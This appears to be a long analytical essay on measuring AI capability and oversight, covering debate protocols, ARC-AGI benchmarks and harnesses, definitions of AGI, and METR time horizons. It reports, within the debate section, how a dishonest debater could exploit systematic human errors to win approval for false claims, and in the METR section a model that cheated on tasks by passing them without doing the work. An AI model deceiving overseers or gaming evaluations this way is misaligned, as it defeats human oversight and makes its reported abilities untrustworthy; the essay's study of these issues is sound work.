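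Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and see the answers. In this example, their bound implies that any such protocol with 95% accuracy needs at least 53 human judgements. They call their protocol instance-optimal because the number of judgements it needs grows at nearly the same rate as the bound, which applies to each individual question and its argument, not just to the worst ones.

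Their guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not only on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Alice must still find an argument with low sensitivity and know the correct answer to each of its parts, and some true claims may have no such argument.

### What the theorems assume about people

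In Li and colleagues' protocol, human judgement is correct by definition. Suppose instead that, in the example above, people judge 1% of the final claims wrongly. An honest Alice would then have an 83% chance of losing at least one of 174 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. She would lose 1% of debates if she were honest and about 2.7% if she were dishonest. Several hundred debates could distinguish the two cases, provided that the errors were random.

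Systematic errors are more serious. The random oracle in doubly-efficient debate allows for people who disagree, but it treats whatever people tend to say as the standard. If most people misunderstand a statistical method, asking more people only measures the misunderstanding more precisely. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed oracles that are wrong on some set of questions as an open problem, and the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still says that future protocols should address systematic human error.

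The theorems also assume that the honest debater can predict human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters have access to O itself, but in practice they would rely on what they learned about people during training. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems.

None of the three papers tests these assumptions on people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that experiments on debate have primarily used language models as both the debaters and the judge, with some positive results. Those experiments can show that debate helps a weak model supervise a stronger one, but a model's mistakes may not resemble a person's. A direct test would ask people the narrow questions that come up at the end of real debates, repeat each question several times, and measure how often people answer wrongly and whether their mistakes fall on the same questions.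 If they do, a dishonest debater could learn to build arguments that end in those questions, and people would approve its false claims however often the debate was repeated.

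## Can tests built from what people can solve show progress toward human-level machines?

Shahaf and Amir, and later Yampolskiy, hoped their classes would make progress in AI measurable. In principle, one AI-complete problem would be enough, because a machine that solved it could solve every other problem people can solve. The only problem proven to be AI-complete is a universal question-answering test, which nobody can run in full. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A few benchmarks use people as the standard, much as in the theory, and include a task only if a panel of people can do it.

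The best-known tests of this kind are the three in the ARC-AGI series, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded. At the launch of the second test, ARC Prize (2025) described AGI as the point at which nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In terms of Yampolskiy's overlapping regions, every task that people find easy would then lie inside the region that machines can solve.

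### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how well it performs a skill it has practised. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours. The same unstated rule, such as coloured objects falling down, turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every cell of the answer has to be right, and even a 3×3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways, so random guessing almost never works. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

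In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Machines did much worse for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% by searching through combinations of simple operations. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, even though language models had grown more than 10,000 times larger. Programs that adapted to each task while working on it reached 55.5% later that year. A preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task. The public release of o3 scored 53% on its medium setting.

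Chollet and colleagues also looked at all the 2020 entries together. The best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but 49% were solved by at least one team. They concluded that nearly half the tasks might be solvable by brute-force search. The second figure is higher only because it pools results across teams, counting a task as solved if any team solved it. The human figures for ARC-AGI-2 also pool results across people.

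### How people can average 60% on tasks that people can always solve

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in each task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. The foundation recruited 407 people to try candidate tasks in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each correct answer. Its launch table listed two human scores, 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average.

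Both scores can be right, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of attempts. Suppose ten people try each of 120 tasks and six of them solve each one, though not always the same six. Each task has then been solved by at least two people, but the average person has solved only 60% of the tasks. Perhaps nobody could solve all 120. A person with an independent 60% chance of solving each task would have less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of solving them all.

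The 100% also results from how ARC Prize chose the tasks. It kept a task only if at least two people solved it in two attempts or fewer, and about nine or ten people tried each one. This filter lets through some very hard tasks. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is still about a 26% chance that a group of ten testers will include at least two who can. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 62%. About a third of the tasks in the study also had more than one test grid, and a task could pass if two people each solved just one of its grids.

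The average also depends on how we calculate it. Chollet and colleagues report 62% for all attempts in the study, 66% for all attempts at test grids after selection, and 75% when they average by task. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and five solve it. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, which is 58%.

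These averages probably understate what the participants could do. The study counted viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had a fixed time and earned $5 per correct answer, so it made sense to skip hard tasks, and each skip counted as a failure.

A vote would also score much higher than the average person. In the example with 120 tasks, six of the ten people agree on the right grid every time, so HumanAverage, the oracle that returns the average human answer, would score 100%. Even two correct answers out of ten could win the vote if the eight wrong answers all differed.

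Leading AI systems scored 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in early 2026. The benchmark's launch table lists human scores of both 60%, for the average person, and 100%, so Deep Think had passed the human level only if the lower score is used.

There is also some doubt about what the later scores measured. The foundation stores each grid as an array of whole numbers, with one number for each colour. Its test prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation took this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data in training. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. If so, the private tasks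 would still be secret, but the models would have practised solving puzzles like them, which Chollet had wanted to exclude.

### Games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The game waits for the player to move, so reflexes don't matter.

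The score measures how quickly a system learns a game, using the number of actions it takes. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² on that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game.

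This rule can rank a system that gets stuck above one that finishes. Suppose one system matches people on the first three levels of a five-level game but never completes level 4, so it scores 6/15, or 40%. Another completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people on each, so it scores 25%. Whether this ranking is right depends on whether we care more about efficient learning or about finishing the game.

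The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the foundation chose them, as it did for ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. In total, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. The private games, which the foundation uses to score models, are harder for both people and machines.

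A different group of people might have done better. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than 1,200 people played an earlier preview and completed over 3,900 games, most of them successfully. The preview had only three public games. All three are among the 25 above, and the paid testers finished them in 16 of 33 plays. People who choose to play a new puzzle game are probably better at such games than people recruited for a paid session.

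The human baseline h was the second-best result among the ten players at launch, and is now the median result among players who completed the level. Players who got stuck don't count, so in the game that two of fourteen players finished, those two set the baseline for the last level. A system that scores 100% therefore plays about as efficiently as a typical *successful* player on every level of every game, which is a much higher standard than matching the typical player.

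The baseline also reflects what people already know. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and the designers tried not to copy existing games. But *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people talked through their thinking as they played, found that they still relied on prior knowledge. If a game works as people expect, they need fewer actions to learn it, and a machine without the same expectations looks less intelligent. The study recommends that future tests challenge familiar assumptions.

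### From under 1% to 99.9%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect within six months of its launch in March 2026. The table gives the main results and the harness used for each. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and it controls what information the model retains between moves and which tools it can use.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
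| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | No harness | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March score was very low. If the games had five levels, a model would score 0.5% by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 test games and completing nothing else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two later models did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%.

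The foundation at first refused to use any harness for its official scores, because a clever one can contain the strategy the model is supposed to discover. A team at Duke University had built a harness around Opus 4.6 while working on a few public games. It raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

OpenAI objected that the official set-up put its model at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings available to any customer, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and another that summarises older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's account is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026),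 but going from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly a fivefold increase, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings like these were fair, unlike a harness made for the benchmark.

The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort, but 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when effort was set to "none".

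In Shahaf and Amir's analysis of the Turing test, the cost depended on whether the person remembered the conversation. People in the foundation's testing centre remembered their thinking from one move to the next, whereas a model in the Standard harness is more like a person who loses their memory after every move and has to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter therefore seems to me fairer for comparing models with people, and the Standard harness fairer for comparing models with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

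With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But it cost much more than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. If people finished 42% of games, as they did on the public set, each completed game cost about $35.

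On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize also wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the benchmark's games are tightly limited, with fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The foundation had already said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

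### Measuring breadth directly

ARC-AGI tests one kind of ability in depth, while other researchers have tried to cover the whole range of human abilities. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which classifies systems as narrow or general and ranks their performance. The ranks run from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than everyone. They gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the top rank among narrow systems. They rated ChatGPT as general but only emerging, and placed no general system above that rank.

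The grid is more informative than a single threshold for AGI, and it compares systems with skilled adults, so a translation program isn't measured against people who speak only one language. But a general system has to reach the required percentile on most of a wide range of tasks, and the grid doesn't specify those tasks. Morris and colleagues left building a benchmark to later work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It bases its score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The paper divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

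| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

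The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so it could solve a calculus problem but could not learn from one day to the next as an employee does. Its total of 57% does not show this gap, and a model could score 90% with no such memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a choice, which they made to favour breadth. Someone who cared only about written work could leave out vision and hearing. GPT-5 would then score 47 of 80 possible points, or 59%, and GPT-4 would score 27 of 80, or 34%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 percentage points to 25 without any change in what either model can do.

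A more serious objection is that many people would not qualify. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues include abilities that well-educated people frequently have, and explicitly avoid combining the knowledge of all such people. But requiring every common ability still produces a composite of many people. Their ten domains contain 47 narrower abilities. If 95% of well-educated adults had each one, and the abilities were independent, only 9% would have all 47. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but it could still be a minority.

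Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. A person who can repeat a long list of digits tends to do well on other mental tests too, which is partly why psychologists use such lists. A memory chip can store billions of digits and do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing each ability separately, so that a good score in one domain isn't taken as evidence of ability in another. The problem remains for abilities they don't test, such as running a project for a year.

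Their definition has a practical advantage over a fixed benchmark, because anybody can write new questions for each ability, and developers can't train a model on questions that nobody has written yet. But two assessors may choose questions of different difficulty and give the same model different scores.

### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

Tests built from tasks people can solve are much better at showing that a system falls short of people than at showing that it has caught up. If people can do a task and a system can't, the system is below the human standard on that task, whatever else it can do. In March 2026, for example, language models, despite their achievements, failed at games that ordinary people had learned in a few minutes.

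A failure is evidence against the whole set-up, including the software around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% partly because that software discarded its reasoning. The meaning of a failure also depends on which people set the standard. A model that can't finish the game that two of fourteen players finished has done worse than those two, but no worse than the other twelve.

Success is harder to interpret. To conclude from one test that a system can do everything people can do, we would need to know that every problem people can solve can be converted into that test's tasks. Nobody has shown that any benchmark is complete in this sense. Such a conversion is especially unlikely for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation excludes letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that the games don't reward education. No permitted game can therefore contain the text of a contract. As with chess, nobody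 knows how to encode the question of whether the contract is valid without answering it first.

An incomplete test can still be good evidence. Psychologists can predict a lot about a person from a few short tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on others. A benchmark could be trusted in the same way if its scores predicted how well systems do on tasks it leaves out. The foundation argues that ARC-AGI-1 did this in late 2024, when it showed the arrival of reasoning models that soon became useful for programming.

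The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less encouraging. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's collection of varied tests, the same as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index the next day, and the comparison may not hold for other versions. Still, a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came with no gain on the index, which suggests that the two don't measure the same thing.

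### Whose tasks count

Majumdar explains mathematically why such tests can disagree. He treats AGI as a relation among an agent, a family of tasks, a distribution μ that sets how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. An agent counts as an AGI if it satisfies nine conditions. The first, breadth, requires the agent to reach some level of performance θ on a task drawn from μ with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5%, the agent may fall below that level on up to one task in twenty.

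His main theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task that the agent does well and one that it does badly. The first distribution always selects the task it does well, and the second always selects the other. If θ lies between the agent's performances on the two tasks, the agent passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

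This works for breadth, but the proof doesn't cover all nine conditions. One requires the agent to improve with experience, and a program that never learns can't satisfy it under any distribution. The proof also relies on extreme distributions. A chess program has "breadth" under a distribution that contains only chess, and few people would accept a definition of generality that allows this.

The theorem matters more for realistic mixtures of tasks. Suppose a system succeeds at 99% of ARC-AGI-3 games and 60% of questions about contracts, and we call it general if it succeeds at 90% of tasks overall. If games make up a proportion w of the tasks, its success rate is 0.99w + 0.6(1 − w), which reaches 90% only when w is at least 0.77. Someone who cares mostly about games would then call the system general and a law firm would not, even though they agree on how well it does at each kind of task.

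Majumdar's claim that *arbitrarily small* changes to the distribution can overturn the verdict is too strong. His theorem requires the change to be larger than δ, the failure rate that the definition allows. If δ is 5% and the agent fails on 1% of tasks, it loses its breadth only if at least 4% of the probability moves to tasks it fails on. A tiny change is enough only if the agent's failure rate is already close to δ.

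He also argues that no finite set of test results can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible distribution. This is true in that no test can distinguish a failure rate of exactly 5% from one slightly above it. But a finite test can support a firm conclusion about the distribution its tasks came from. Astra's score of 99.9% implies that it finished all 55 games, given that the public games have no more than ten levels. If those games were a random sample of what the foundation's designers produce, we could be 95% confident that Astra would fail to finish less than about 5.3% of any further games they made. This conclusion would not cover contracts, or games by designers with different ideas.

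Another of his theorems is that no program can certify AGI without error. It relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given nontrivial behaviour. This rules out a perfect certifier for all agents and an unlimited range of tasks. But an evaluator could run an agent on every task in a finite list, with a fixed budget for each.

Majumdar concludes from these results that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". This is true of forecasts that don't specify the tasks. But people could check a prediction that some system will be able to do 95% of the tasks that office workers did in 2025, for no more than their wages, because it specifies both the tasks and the budget.

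A complete problem would remove the dependence on μ, at least for tasks that people can solve. A system that solved such a problem without error, and had the resources to convert other tasks into it, would succeed at all of those tasks, however often each one came up. Majumdar proves that the score an agent is guaranteed over all distributions of a finite set of tasks is its score on its worst task. No person is generally intelligent by that standard or by Yampolskiy's definition.

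## Can the time people need serve as a scale of difficulty?

Complexity classes describe whole families of questions, so they cannot rank the tasks inside a family. Adding two 40-digit numbers takes a person much longer than adding 12 and 7, but both sums are instances of the same easy problem. The classes also don't account for mistakes. A scale of difficulty can avoid both limitations by giving each task a number and scoring a system by the point on the scale where it starts to fail more often than it succeeds.

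The best-known scale of this kind is the time a skilled person takes. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it to measure a system's "time horizon", the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Shahaf and Amir's timed oracle also counts human time, but as a function of the question's length, whereas METR times people with a clock. The horizon is measured in the time people need, not in how long a system can keep working, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

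### Timing people and testing machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Finding a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

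METR's contractors had an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. The study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

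A task has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this rule, checking every pair of clauses in a 1,000-clause contract counts as a 30-second task, although it would take one person two years.

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

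p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the fraction is 1/2 when t = h. The exponent b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^b, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^b, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. This is why METR works with the logarithm of human time.

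Two published values are enough to work out a curve. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on the original suite, and its published 80% horizon was 27 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^b = 4, which gives b = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. For an eight-hour task, the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.58), or about 43%.

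This calculation is only illustrative, because such a curve can fit any two points exactly, so two points cannot test its shape. The inputs are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With b unchanged, the two ends of that interval give success rates of 30% and 63% on the eight-hour task.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, on which the success rate halves with each additional h of task length. An agent would follow this curve if its chance of making a fatal mistake were the same in every minute's worth of human work. For Opus 4.5, the curve predicts 32% success on an eight-hour task and an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the published 27 minutes. The model evidently fails at more short tasks than a constant rate of mistakes would imply.

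### Results so far

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. The first four rows below are January estimates, made before the correction. The last three come from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports it for October 2026.

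| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

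The January estimates imply that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these rates. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the same progress look faster.

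How much the horizon grows also depends on how reliable the system has to be. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 1.4 times as long, at 70 minutes against 49. The newer model is therefore a large improvement for someone who can check the work and throw away half of it, but a modest one for someone who needs four successes in five.

Many jobs need much higher reliability than that, and the method gives almost no guidance at those levels. The curve above would put the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about seven seconds. The later figures for the same model, 4.9 hours and 49 minutes, would put it at about 45 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, and says measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

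### Few long tasks and uncertain times

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is twice the length of the longest task. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original data also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the horizons of most leading models of 2025 fell. Because the topics were public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, even without meaning to.

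With so few tasks, a handful can change a result considerably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the tasks that METR had published, and the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few eight-hour research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

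Failures on very easy tasks can also raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The fitted formula assigns very short tasks almost no chance of failure, so a few failures there flatten the curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, as one would expect of a more reliable model.

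The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. When METR tried to correct for this, the leading models' 50% horizons fell by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

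METR replies that the rate of growth matters more than any one horizon. If every task really took a tenth of its recorded time, every horizon would be ten times too long, but the growth rate would stay the same. Since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, a forecast based on the original rate of 207 days per doubling would be off by about 23 months. However, METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors affecting only the long tasks, whose times METR has mostly guessed, could distort the recent acceleration.

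The obvious remedy is to add long tasks, but they are expensive to write and time. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors says that the team made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable when the best model had a horizon of two hours, but models' horizons soon became too long for the suite to measure well.

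### Whose time counts

People who know a project finish tasks in it much faster than equally skilled people who don't. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real repairs from METR's own software, and they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models succeeded about as often as their time horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than the maintainers' times would have predicted. The test covered only a handful of repairs, but METR accepts the general point and compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

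METR's task lengths, like the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3, also leave out everyone who failed, even though contractors often had less than a 50% chance of completing the longer tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the contractors, the human 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because contractors earned more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on, and some lacked the right expertise.

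This makes it hard to place human level on the scale. Kwa and colleagues write that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, since its success rate might never fall to 50% no matter how long the task is. The people they timed had a horizon of 1.5 hours. Human level lies somewhere between 1.5 hours and infinity, depending on how we count the tasks that people start but do not finish.

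### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating here roughly means passing a task without doing it as intended. According to METR's post, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve, the model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats the cheating. R&D World gives the figures.

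| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13–11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

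The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At the recent rate of 89 days per doubling, the choice of rule makes as much difference as 13 months of progress. METR's usual rule is sensible for an employer, because an agent that fakes a result has not done the work. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes may overestimate the model's ability.

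### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each comes with complete instructions, and a program can mark the result. None involves dealing with other people or other AI agents, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Automatic marking creates another problem, because companies can train their models on any task that a program can mark. METR accepts that it is hard to write such tasks without overestimating how well models will do at real work.

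Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a resource is limited or the surroundings change. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length. But they improved at about the same rate on both, which suggests that models could become able to do messy work too, though later than tidy work. This evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks had complete instructions and automatic marking. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on a marking program.

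METR does not claim that a system with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of anybody's job. Most jobs consist of poorly specified tasks that involve other people, and some tasks are worth handing to a system only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR also warns against speculating about horizons of months or years. Its suite contains no tasks in which an agent consults a manager, so METR cannot use it to determine whether a system with a three-year horizon would need the supervision that a person gets on a three-year project.

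### Does human time predict what machines find difficult?

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines. This was true of METR's original suite, where the models' average success fell steadily with the logarithm of human time. A straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

It is much harder to predict whether a particular model will succeed at a particular task. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate is therefore mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and something other than length separates the two groups.

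*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern in METR's data on 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on a system's ability and a task's length.

They estimated how difficult each task is for machines mainly from which systems succeeded at it, then compared the result with human time. Human time predicted difficulty for machines well over the whole range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes that difficulty hardly rose. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart would show the same tenfold increase for both.

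A curve with this flat stretch predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did. The advantage was largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as systems from the GPT-4 period. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates of past progress more than the latest figures. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat or steep stretch for tasks longer than any in the current suite.

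Time spent on instructions and submission may help explain the flat stretch. According to METR's notes on the recordings, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. So one ten-minute task could contain 2.5 minutes of actual work and another 7.5. If this extra time varies independently of difficulty, it would blur the relationship most on short tasks, because it makes up only a small part of long ones.

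Outside software, the scale is less reliable. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other tasks, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. METR also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, so a horizon of several hours in software does not predict how well the same model will do physical tasks.

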